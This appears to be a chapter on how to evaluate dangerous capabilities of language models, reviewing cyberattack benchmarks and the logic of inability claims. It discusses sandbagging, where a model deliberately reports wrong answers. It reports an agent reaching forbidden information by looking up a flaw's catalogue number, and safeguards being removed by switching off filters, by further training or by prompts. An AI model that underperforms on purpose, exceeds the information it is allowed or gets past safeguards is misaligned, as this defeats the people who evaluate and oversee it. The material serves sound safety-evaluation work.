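Harding and Sharadin require a model to succeed reliably across a range of queries before it counts as having a capability. One run on one query is not enough to show that a model has the capability if it succeeds, or lacks it if it fails. Kevin might guess right about a single vase. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a nonzero chance of producing any answer that a real language model could give, but it has almost no capabilities.

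They relax this requirement for some harms. In a note, they say that even one set of circumstances that leads a model to produce hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern, so the reliability required depends on the capability. It also seems to depend on whether the user can recognise a success. A model that gives good medical advice once in a thousand attempts is useless to a patient who can't tell which advice is good, but one that writes a working cyberattack equally rarely is useful to an attacker who can test each attempt automatically.

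A person or model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. Someone who can spot forgeries may miss one because the room is dark. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, call the underlying capacity *competence* and its display on a particular occasion *performance*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) consider it a bias to overlook such obstacles when judging models.

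Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, express the problem as a formula for a benchmark score *s*:

*s* = *M*(*D*, π, δ, ρ, *f*) + ε.

Here *D* is the set of test items, π the prompting method, δ the procedure for choosing tokens, ρ the rule for reading and scoring answers, and *f* the model. *M* is the evaluation procedure that combines them, and ε is noise. A low score could come from any of these. Li and his colleagues found that one of their models lost 47 per cent of its score on BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems, after a further round of training. The model often gave the correct answer but then carried on writing, because the training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. This made its reasoning seem to have deteriorated. When they restored the signal without changing the training data, the score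 rose from 25 to 66, higher than before the extra training.

The distinction between competence and performance can also make a claim of capability impossible to refute, if a developer's critics can blame every failure on the test conditions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues only that an *isolated* failure rarely rules out a capability when there is otherwise good reason to attribute it. Failure under many different conditions is much stronger evidence that the capability is missing, though how much stronger depends on which conditions the evaluators left out.

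### Success by coincidence

A model can succeed at a task by luck or fail because of bad conditions. To account for both, what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis defines a model as having a capability if it reliably succeeds in some background conditions. They suspect that most people who work on machine learning have something like this definition in mind, but they think it is too generous in crediting models with capabilities.

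Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 no matter what she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which happens to be the sum. Or suppose she tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it picks 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add, because in both cases it was doing something else that gave the same output as adding.

Reliable success can also be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and memorised which are forgeries. Or he may be sorting the vases by their condition, when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin cite the case of BERT, an early language model. It scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, but largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which these rules gave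 wrong answers, its performance fell. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a dataset for testing whether it could tell causes from effects. People still disagree about how much of what language models do is like this. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people credit the models with human-like capacities and others see only shallow pattern matching.

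However, discounting coincidental success may be a mistake when assessing whether a model could cause harm. A model that has memorised one working attack can give it to a user even if it could never devise another, so potential targets have to worry about what Schwarz calls effective ability. Harding and Sharadin allow for such cases by distinguishing general abilities from abilities in a particular setting. Kevin, for example, could make a good living at an auction house that sells only vases he has memorised.

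### What "trying" means for a language model

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the orthodox analysis. Let φ stand for any act, such as adding two numbers. Once evaluators have fixed an operationalisation, a model can φ if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds across queries: *if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at φing, then the model succeeds in φing.*

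"Trying" is their shorthand for producing output that is directed at φing. They take no position on whether models have intentions. An explanation of this kind is good, on their view, if it predicts what the model would have done had the input been different, so evaluators can check it by changing the input. The model counts as trying to φ if it meets two conditions:

- Its output changes when evaluators change the input in a way that matters to φing.
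- Its output stays the same when they change the input in a way that doesn't matter to φing.

If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", evaluators can test whether it is trying to add by changing the question. If they change 23 to 24, a model that is adding should give a different answer. If they ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", it should still answer 57. The model instructed to always output 57 will do so even when 23 becomes 24, so it isn't trying to add. The model instructed to pick a random number may well pick a different one when evaluators only replace the plus sign with the word "plus", so it isn't trying to add either. To confirm that the model instructed to output 57 is just repeating a number, evaluators can change the number in its instruction and check whether the output changes to match.

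The full procedure is to generate many queries, run them under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that doesn't count as trying, and measure how often the model succeeds in the rest. Suppose a model gets 100 addition questions, refuses to answer 60 of them, and gets 36 of the other 40 right. Its ordinary score is 36 per cent. But a stock refusal doesn't change when the numbers do, so the refusals don't count as attempts, and the model succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result is less trustworthy if the model tries only a narrow range of queries.

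This definition suits dangerous-capability evaluations, which need to separate what a model won't do from what it can't do. Harding and Sharadin use it to explain the effects of safety training based on people's ratings of a model's answers. Such training makes a model much less likely to try harmful things, but it mostly doesn't affect whether the model succeeds when it does try. They point out that a little further training easily undoes the effect and suitable prompts get around it.

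A prompt that shows a model a few solved examples helps get it to try the intended task instead of another. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Since different prompts suit different models, Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best, even if that requires different prompts.

### Objections to the account

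Harding and Sharadin admit that their test for whether a model is trying doesn't work for every capability. In translation, almost any change to the source text calls for a different output, so there may be no harmless change for evaluators to make. It may also be hard to know how much evaluators must reword a question before the model can no longer rely on a memorised answer. And behavioural tests can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. In such cases, they say, evaluators may have to study the computations inside the model.

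Deliberate underperformance is a further problem. Suppose a model works out the correct sum and then reports a number one higher. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the phrasing does, so evaluators who rely on these two conditions would conclude that it was trying to add and record its answers as sincere attempts that failed. The definition itself may still classify this case correctly, because the best explanation of the answers is that the model is avoiding the correct sum.

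Lehrer's objection about the red sweets also applies to models. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech. It would then be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, in which case the definition implies that it still can.

Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether this conditional is definitely true or false, because they mean so little by "trying". If the objection succeeds, they could adopt the repair that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for people, which requires some practically available action that would lead to φing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The repair is controversial. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional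 Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, replies to Mandelkern and colleagues and offers a new explanation of why Lehrer's objection is so powerful.

The case of perfect safety training matters to evaluators mainly if the training would stay perfect. An attacker with the model's weights may be able to train away its reluctance. The result would be a different model under Harding and Sharadin's convention, but that distinction would not matter to the attacker.

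### The logical form of capability and inability claims

The orthodox analysis and Harding and Sharadin's both say that there are *some* conditions in which the model does well enough. To put this in terms of task specifications, let *S* be the set of admissible specifications, *r*(*s*) the model's success rate under a specification *s*, and *t* the success rate that counts as good enough. Then:

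- The model has the capability if and only if *r*(*s*) ≥ *t* for some *s* in *S*.
- The model lacks the capability if and only if *r*(*s*) < *t* for every *s* in *S*.

The threat model determines which specifications belong in *S*. If the concern is a criminal gang, *S* should contain the prompts, tools and budgets that a gang could use. The success condition has to be the same throughout *S*, since otherwise a model could count as capable only because one scoring rule was lenient. *S* should not include specifications that give the model the answer, and Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying is partly meant to exclude them.

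A capability claim needs only one specification under which the model succeeds, but an inability claim needs the model to fail under every specification in *S*, or an argument that it would fail under the untested ones. Adding specifications to *S* can therefore make a true inability claim false, while a true capability claim stays true. Lowering *t* has the same effect. If even one success would be a disaster, *t* must be close to zero, and the inability claim then requires that the model almost never succeeds under any specification in *S*.

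Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators test a model in several sets of background conditions and conclude that it lacks the capability if there is no set in which it reliably succeeds. But evaluators who have tried only some sets can't rule out that the model would reliably succeed in another.

Evaluators could not test every possible specification of a task. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, describes a task as a space with a dimension for each way in which its instances can vary. For a maze-solving task, the dimensions might include the width, the height and the layout of the walls. The number of samples needed to explore such a space equally thoroughly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of possible specifications likewise grows exponentially with the number of choices evaluators make. If they had ten options each for the wording, the information,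 the steps, the tools and the budget, there would be 100,000 combinations, and a sixth choice with ten options would raise the total to a million.

Another approach is to give up the yes-or-no verdict. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, defines capability as a success rate under a stated condition:

Cap(*X*; *a*) = *P*(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*)).

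*X* = 1 means that the model succeeds at the task, and *A* is the state of the task's prerequisites, the earlier results it depends on. "Do" means that the evaluators set this state themselves. They can leave the model to work out the prerequisites, give it correct ones, or give it false ones. In the library example, one prerequisite for translating the program is knowing how Python rounds halves. To use invented numbers, a model might succeed in 20 per cent of runs if it has to find this out, 90 per cent if the evaluators tell it, and 5 per cent if they tell it something false. This profile is more informative than a verdict of "can" or "cannot", and evaluators can measure it without searching through *S*. Without that search, however, they can't tell whether the model would do better under a specification they haven't considered.

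### Two bounds from failed tests

Statistics can show how much a run of failures proves. Suppose a model fails all of 30 independent runs under one specification. If its true success rate is *r*, the probability of this is (1 − *r*)³⁰. That probability falls to 5 per cent when

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's success rate under this specification is at most about 9.5 per cent. This is a weak result if rare successes matter. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, they would need about 300 failures in a row.

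Now suppose they draw 60 specifications at random from *S*, and the model's success rate falls short of *t* under every one. If *p* is the share of *S* under which the model would reach *t*, the probability that all 60 draws miss it is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

So they can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 5 per cent of *S* works.

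The calculation assumes that the evaluators know whether the model reaches *t* under each specification they draw, which requires repeated runs. If they run each of the 60 specifications only once and the model fails every time, they get an upper bound of 4.9 per cent on its *average* success rate across *S*. If *t* is 50 per cent, the model could still reach *t* under nearly 10 per cent of *S*, because a success rate of 50 per cent on a tenth of the specifications would raise the average to only about 5 per cent.

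Neither bound limits the chance of success for someone who searches for a specification that works. The 9.5 per cent bound applies only to the specification that the evaluators ran, and she can use another. The 5 per cent bound allows up to 5,000 working specifications in a set of 100,000, and she needs only one. She can also do better than random draws by reading the model's mistakes, keeping the changes that help, and copying methods that have worked for other people, so the success rate of random draws is a poor estimate of her chances.

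Maisy's safe is the extreme case. If evaluators dialled 60 random combinations, all 60 would almost certainly fail, and the evaluators could correctly conclude that at most about 5 per cent of combinations open the safe. Only one in ten billion does, but the thief who knows that combination opens the safe on the first attempt.

### What follows from one inability claim to another

Developers may want to combine several inability claims, or extend a claim from the case they tested to a similar one. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, works out which inferences of this kind are valid. The starting point is Coalition Logic, a logic of what groups of agents can bring about. A group can *ensure* a result if it has a joint action that leads to the result whatever everyone else does. The group is unable to ensure the result if, for each of its joint actions, there is something the others could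 do that would prevent it. The main laws are these:

| | Valid inference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger goals | Unable to ensure a weaker goal, so unable to ensure a stronger one | Unable to ensure a stronger goal, so unable to ensure a weaker one |
| Conjunctions | Unable to ensure *A*, so unable to ensure *A* and *B* together | Unable to ensure *A* and *B* together, so unable to ensure at least one of them |
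| Disjunctions | Unable to ensure "*A* or *B*", so unable to ensure *A* and unable to ensure *B* | Unable to ensure *A* and unable to ensure *B*, so unable to ensure "*A* or *B*" |
| Added collaborators | A larger group is unable, so any smaller group within it is unable | A smaller group is unable, so a larger group is unable |

The law about stronger goals shows why a strict success condition is a bad basis for an inability claim. A model that can't write a Go program to list the overdue books in their original order may still be able to write one that lists them in some order. If that is all an attacker needs, failing the stricter task doesn't show that the model can't help the attacker.

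In Wang's counterexample for conjunctions, an agent has two possible actions, one leading to *A* and the other to *B*, so it can ensure either result but not both. A model whose budget is enough for either of two jobs but not both is in the same position, so its failure to finish both does not show that there is one it can't do.

Clem can be sure of hitting the dartboard but not of hitting a chosen half, which illustrates the law for disjunctions. Similarly, a model might be able to be sure of getting into a network even if evaluators show, for each of ten weaknesses, that it can't be sure of getting in through that one.

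Wang's example of collaboration is two agents who reach a goal only if both choose the same particular action, so they can ensure it together but not alone. A model's failure on its own therefore doesn't show that it couldn't succeed with a skilled person or with other models. But if the model and a skilled person can't ensure a result together, the model can't ensure it alone.

Even if one side can't ensure success, the other side may not be able to ensure its failure. Wang illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ, so neither player has a choice that guarantees a win. Similarly, an attacker's inability to guarantee a break-in doesn't mean that the defenders can guarantee to prevent one.

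These laws all concern guaranteed outcomes rather than success rates. An attacker whose attack works 99 times out of 100 is therefore unable, in Wang's sense, to ensure that it succeeds. Wang warns that this inability does not fully guarantee safety, because the harm may still occur under some combinations of actions. The logic also covers only a single round of action and leaves out limits on knowledge, resources and computing power.

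The valid inferences in the table still hold for success rates, as long as *t* stays the same. Under any specification, a model can't achieve both *A* and *B* more often than it achieves *A*, or achieve *A* more often than it achieves "*A* or *B*". A larger group can do at least as well as a smaller one, provided that the extra members are free to do nothing. The invalid inferences remain invalid. For example, suppose *t* is 50 per cent and a model has two independent ways into a network, each of which works in 40 per cent of runs. The model falls short of *t* on each, but if it can try both in the same run, it gets in 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 per cent of the time.

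## Experiments that change the wording or the information given

The simplest way to find out how much a specification matters is to change one thing in the instructions and rerun the task with the same model. The clearest experiments of this kind with dangerous capabilities come from cybersecurity, because researchers can rebuild old software flaws on isolated computers and check automatically whether an attack worked. Exploiting a flaw means using it to do something the software should not allow. If the flaw is already public, an attacker can read a description of it. Otherwise, the attacker may have to find it first.

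### With and without a public description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on 15 flaws in real software, most of them from the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The models had a simple scaffold with a web browser, a terminal and a search engine. When given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 per cent). The other nine models exploited none, even with the descriptions. Language may explain one of GPT-4's two failures with descriptions, since that flaw's description was in Chinese and the instructions were in English.

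The descriptions probably helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them, which complicates Fang and colleagues' conclusion that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the descriptions had only told the agent which flaw to attack, it should have exploited about 87 per cent of the flaws it found unaided, which is four of the five. Five cases are very few, however. The agent also took slightly fewer actions without the description (21.3 on average, against 24.3), even though it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspected that it was running out of space in its context window, and thought that better planning would help.

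A description doesn't always make such a difference. CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 40 flaws in web applications. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects results showing that, with five attempts at each flaw, the best of the three original agents exploited four flaws (10 per cent) without a description and five (12.5 per cent) with one. On single attempts, the best rate was 8 per cent without a description and 7 per cent with one. *PenForge* (2026) describes a later agent that exploited 12 of the 40 flaws without descriptions, more than the original agents managed with them.

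### Benchmarks with graded information

Later benchmarks vary the information in steps. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. An agent has to write an input that makes the program crash because of the flaw. There are four levels of information:

- Level 0 gives the agent the program's source code.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.
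- Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the program crashed.
- Level 3 adds the developers' repair, which reveals what was wrong.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 per cent of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4 per cent at level 1, and did much better still at levels 2 and 3. The description helped less with the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The model reproduced five of these at level 0 and eight at level 1. This may be because a description of an older flaw helps the model retrieve related information from its training data. But the numbers are small, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws at level 1.

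The low score at level 0 can understate GPT-4.1's ability to find flaws, because the agent may look for any flaw but succeeds only if it finds the one on record. Its input must crash the old version of the program but not the repaired version, so an agent that finds a different flaw, which the repair didn't touch, fails. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the level 0 task on the latest versions of 431 projects and counted any real flaw, they confirmed 25 previously unreported flaws, including seven found by GPT-4.1.

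*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which software companies had paid rewards. The agents were tested with four levels of information about each flaw: none, its general category, the category and the title of the original report, and the whole report. Each agent had up to three attempts. The agents succeeded on between 0 and 12.5 per cent of the flaws with no information, and on between 32.5 and 67.5 per cent with the whole report. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 0 to 55 per cent.

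The ranking of the agents changed too. OpenAI's Codex scaffold with the model o3 ranked first with no information, finding 12.5 per cent of the flaws, but fourth with the whole report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a plain scaffold ranked first with the whole report, though it had found only 5 per cent of the flaws unaided. These differences are based on only a few flaws, but they are a reason not to infer an agent's skill in one condition from its skill in the other.

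The higher scores can't be attributed to the report alone, because at the fullest level the agents also received a script that checks whether the attack has worked and any account details the attack needed. They knew more about the success condition as well as the flaw.

Together, the eight agents found flaws worth $5,825 in rewards when given no information and $8,830 when told only the category of the flaw, counting each flaw once. The standard list has fewer than a thousand categories, so an attacker who knew nothing about a program could try each one in turn. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues compare the hint to extra computation. Maisy could not do the same with ten billion combinations to dial. When an attacker could replace a hint with trial and error, an evaluator who withholds it is testing a weaker attacker than the real one.

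Agents may also get more information than evaluators intend. One report's title contained the flaw's catalogue number, and the agent Claude Code used it to look up the flaw's public documentation. The run counted as a success at the information level where the agent was supposed to have only the category and the title.

Newer models still benefit from hints. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 110 flaws in web applications and on eight simulated company networks. For the web applications, some runs gave the agents only the site's address, others added the pages that contained flaws, and others also added the type of each flaw. Without hints, GPT-5.5 did best of the six agents, succeeding on 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, its rates rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent.

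Much of the difficulty lay in reaching the right page. GPT-5.5 detected 35 per cent of the flaws two steps from the starting page and 11 per cent of those six steps away. Naming the pages raised the agents' success rates by as much as 22 percentage points.

These rates are averages over three attempts. Without hints, GPT-5.5 solved 28.2 per cent of the web tasks and 43.9 per cent of the network tasks in at least one of the three attempts. Two further attempts therefore raised its solve rate by most of the amount that the hints did. The hints seem often to have made GPT-5.5 more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

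### Finding a flaw and using a described one

Giving a model more information may reveal a capability it already had, or may test a different one. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares two versions of a task. In one, the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw, along with a crash report, and has to repair the program. In the other, it receives only the program and the means to build it, and has to find a flaw, prove that the flaw is real, and repair it. The table gives the success rates on 920 flaws, with each run limited to $10 and 90 minutes unless noted.

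| Model | Repaired a supplied flaw | Found and repaired any flaw | Found and repaired the flaw on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Opus 4.6 seemed far worse than GPT-5.4 at finding flaws under the cost limit but nearly caught up without it, so most of the gap came from its higher price. The success condition also affects scores. Shi and colleagues count the repair of any real flaw as a success. If they had required the flaw on record, as the *CyberGym* benchmark does, GPT-5.4 would have scored 22.2 per cent instead of 65.9.

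A model may be good at exploiting flaws that have been described to it but bad at finding them, or the reverse. Which ability evaluators should test depends on the threat model. Many attackers target publicly known flaws that a system's owners haven't yet fixed. These attackers have the description, so a test that withholds it would understate the danger. Attackers looking for undiscovered flaws have no description to use, and success with a description is poor evidence that a model can find such flaws. The claim that GPT-4 cannot exploit these 15 flaws was therefore false for attackers who have the descriptions but nearly true for those who don't.

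Telling a model that its Go program must print exactly what the Python program prints only clarifies the task, whereas telling it which Go function rounds halves to even does part of the work. Such a hint may not help a model whose difficulties lie elsewhere. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the creators of EVMbench, a set of 120 flaws in programs that run on blockchains, concluded that finding the flaws was the main bottleneck. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes nearly the opposite result for 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agents had the repair for each flaw, and all nine models reached the faulty code in at least 38 cases. Yet of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached the next major stage of an attack, and only for one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, had the same information and ran code of its own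 choosing in 18 cases, so the public models must have lacked something else.

An agent can also do a different job from the one in its instructions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and asked for working attacks. To prove that an attack had worked, the agent had to retrieve a secret code from the target. GPT-5.5 retrieved the code in 210 cases, but used the supplied flaw in only 120 of them. In some cases where an agent used a different flaw, it had judged the supplied one useless and searched for another.

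Wang and colleagues count only the 120 as successes, which makes sense if the aim is to compare agents or to judge how serious a particular flaw is. For an inability claim, the 210 are more relevant, because the owner of a system is no safer when an attacker gets in through a flaw other than the intended one.

### Prompt format and answer format

Evaluators can also change the wording of a task without adding any information. They might replace "Question" with "Q", move a line break, or put the instructions after the text instead of before it. These changes wouldn't matter to a competent person, but they can change what a language model writes, and therefore its score.

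Part of any such change may come from the scoring. Suppose a program marks an answer as correct only if it contains the words "The answer is B". One prompt leads the model to write exactly that, and another leads it to write "Option B is right, because...". The model's score falls although its answers are just as good. To separate the two effects, evaluators can keep the answers and have a person, or a second model, mark them by their meaning. If the gap between the prompts disappears, it came from rigid answer-matching. If it remains, the wording affected the answers themselves. (The model that gave correct answers and then carried on writing, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, shows how large a loss of this kind can be.)

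Differences in how models behave as agents can end a run early. In the CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run because there was no user to reply. The model succeeded on only about 2.5 per cent of the flaws. An instruction to carry on without asking might have raised that figure, but readers could not tell this from the score alone. Current benchmarks still have this problem. Claude Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions in the ExploitGym tests, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same instructions for every model may favour some over others. They think that tailored instructions might improve the results.

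The answer format can inflate a score as well as depress it. Tests of hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, often use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25 per cent right. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

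*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

If a model guesses blindly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 55 per cent means that it knows 40 per cent of the answers. But the options may reveal the answer. In a harmless example, the model must choose which Go function rounds halves to the nearest even number from Floor, Round, RoundToEven and Trunc. A model that has never seen a Go manual can pick the right one from its name, but it might still not think of using that function when it translates the library's program.

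Evaluators can check for such shortcuts by showing a model the options without the question. If it still chooses correctly much more than a quarter of the time, the options contain clues to the answer. Evaluators can also remove the clues by asking for an open answer, but then somebody has to judge whether it is correct, and a model that knows the fact may leave it out because it misunderstood what the evaluators wanted. Like a description of a flaw, multiple-choice options give the model information that an open question does not, so a high score is weak evidence that someone could get the same knowledge out of the model by asking for it. A low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, if it was trying to answer correctly and the scoring program could read its answers.

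### Refusals scored as inability

A scoring program that checks only whether the target system was compromised will record the same result for a model that refuses to attack it and a model that tries and fails. Words such as "exploit" and "attack" can be enough to trigger a refusal, so alarming instructions may lower the score of a model that could do the task.

Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments under special agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 flaws under these conditions. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on and used the ordinary instructions, it exploited none. The filters stopped it before it had used a single tool in 88.2 per cent of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond initial exploration. An evaluator with ordinary access could have reported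 a success rate of zero, which would be accurate for the product with its safeguards but would not measure what the model can do if an attacker gets past them.

Switching off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model has learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times in the same experiments, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23 times.

The scaffold a model runs in can affect how often it refuses a task. Zhang and colleagues found that o3 refused 14.1 per cent of the time in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 0.37 per cent of the time in their own. They suggest that this is because Codex has standing instructions that tell the model to be safe, and because their own prompt explained that the work was for a legitimate reward programme. The first reason seems more plausible, because the agents in Codex received nearly the same task prompt, including the explanation about the reward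 programme. Despite the refusals, o3 exploited more of the described flaws in Codex (47.5 per cent) than in the other scaffold (37.5 per cent), so the refusal rate is a poor guide to which scaffold gets better results from a model.

Evaluators can leave refusals out of the calculation, as Harding and Sharadin's procedure requires. Liu and colleagues did this with 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to attack a network. Excluding refusals is fairer than counting them as failures, but it can bias the result if the model refuses some kinds of task more than others. For example, a model that refuses mainly the hard tasks will look more capable than it is. Evaluators also can't calculate a result this way if the model refuses every task.

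Some failures are harder to classify. In the ExploitGym tests, Opus 4.7 succeeded on seven flaws and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unusable, and spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It may have misjudged the flaws, or its training may have made it quick to give up on this kind of work, but the score would be the same in both cases.

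Evaluators also test versions of a model that the developer has trained not to refuse, often called "helpful-only" versions. These make a real attempt at every task, or at least many more of them, so their failures are better evidence of inability. They also resemble what an attacker with the model's weights could produce.

### Precise specifications and uneven performance

Today's models complete some long programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours, but fail at others that look no harder. One suggested explanation is that they do best when the task has a precise specification and a result they can check. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gave this as a possible reason why agents did better on a newer set of its programming tasks than on its main set. It also suggested that AI companies already train their models on similar tasks.

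A researcher looked for such patterns in METR's main set and found very little. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take human experts longer, so the researcher used the expert time for each task to predict the models' success rate, then measured how far the actual rate differed from the prediction. If the prediction is 50 per cent and the models succeed 80 per cent of the time, the task is easier for them than its length suggests. The researcher averaged these differences over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus).

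GPT-5.4 then inspected each task with the same tools as an agent attempting it, and graded the task on about 25 features. These included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether it got useful error messages, and whether known methods were enough to solve the task. The three features that the researcher had chosen in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Among the other features, only the sufficiency of known methods was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures.

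This is a weak test of the explanation. A program can grade every task in the set, so all the tasks have fairly definite success conditions, and a feature that hardly varies can't explain much. The grades came from a model, and the researcher checked only some of them by hand. None of the features directly covered how clear the instructions were; the closest ones concerned whether an agent could tell how well it was doing. The researcher still believes the unevenness is real, but now thinks it is harder to explain with simple, measurable properties of tasks.

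The analysis also compares different tasks, which differ in many ways besides their specifications. A better test would give the same models a vague and a precise version of each task, with the same success condition for both.

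## Experiments that divide a task into steps

Evaluators can divide a task into steps without changing its goal. They can give the model one step at a time, start it partway through, or let it attempt the whole task and record how far it gets. The choice matters most for long tasks, where a model can be good at every step and still rarely finish.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The probability of finishing the task is then *p*³². A model that is 90 per cent reliable at each step finishes in about 3 per cent of runs (0.9³² ≈ 0.034), while one that is 98 per cent reliable finishes in about 52 per cent. An evaluator who measured only how often each model finished would think the first nearly incapable, although its reliability at each step is only eight percentage points lower.

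The calculation assumes that one failed step ends the run. An agent that notices a failure and tries again can do far better. If the 90 per cent model gets a second try at each step, its reliability per step rises to 99 per cent, and it finishes 72 per cent of runs. With a third try, it finishes 97 per cent. These figures assume that the agent notices each mistake, that the mistake does no lasting damage, and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Retrying does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

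Failures may also cluster in the same runs. A model might understand the task correctly in 90 per cent of runs and get every step right, but misunderstand it in the other 10 per cent and get every step wrong. Its reliability at each step would still be 90 per cent, but it would finish the task in 90 per cent of runs instead of 3 per cent.

Steps of unequal difficulty cause the opposite error. A model that always completes 31 of the 32 steps, but completes the last one in only 10 per cent of runs, has an average reliability of about 97.2 per cent per step. Putting that average into the formula gives a 40 per cent chance of finishing the task, when the real chance is 10 per cent.

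### Combining the results of separate steps

Evaluators sometimes estimate an agent's chance of completing a task by multiplying its chances of completing each step, because repeated failures at the whole task prove little. Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this method to test self-proliferation, an AI agent's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes the method. Phuong and colleagues divided each task into milestones, set up the state an agent would be in at the start of each one, and ran the agent ten times from there. They then combined the results into an upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task in one trial.

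One of these tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 unguided runs, and the estimate using milestones put the upper bound on the success rate below 1 in 2,700. Without the milestones, 40 failures would have given a much weaker bound of about 8.6 per cent, or 1 in 12, assuming every success rate is equally likely beforehand, as Phuong and colleagues did for each milestone.

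The difference comes entirely from multiplying the four rates together, so the stronger bound is only as reliable as the prepared starting points. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that these may differ from the states an agent reaches by itself, and cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. This could happen because an agent finds a route that skips a milestone, or because it learns something in the earlier steps that an agent started halfway through doesn't know.

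The bound also covers only a single attempt, and an agent could make thousands.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a whole cyberattack and its steps together. AISI's large set of short hacking exercises tests particular skills in isolation, but a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

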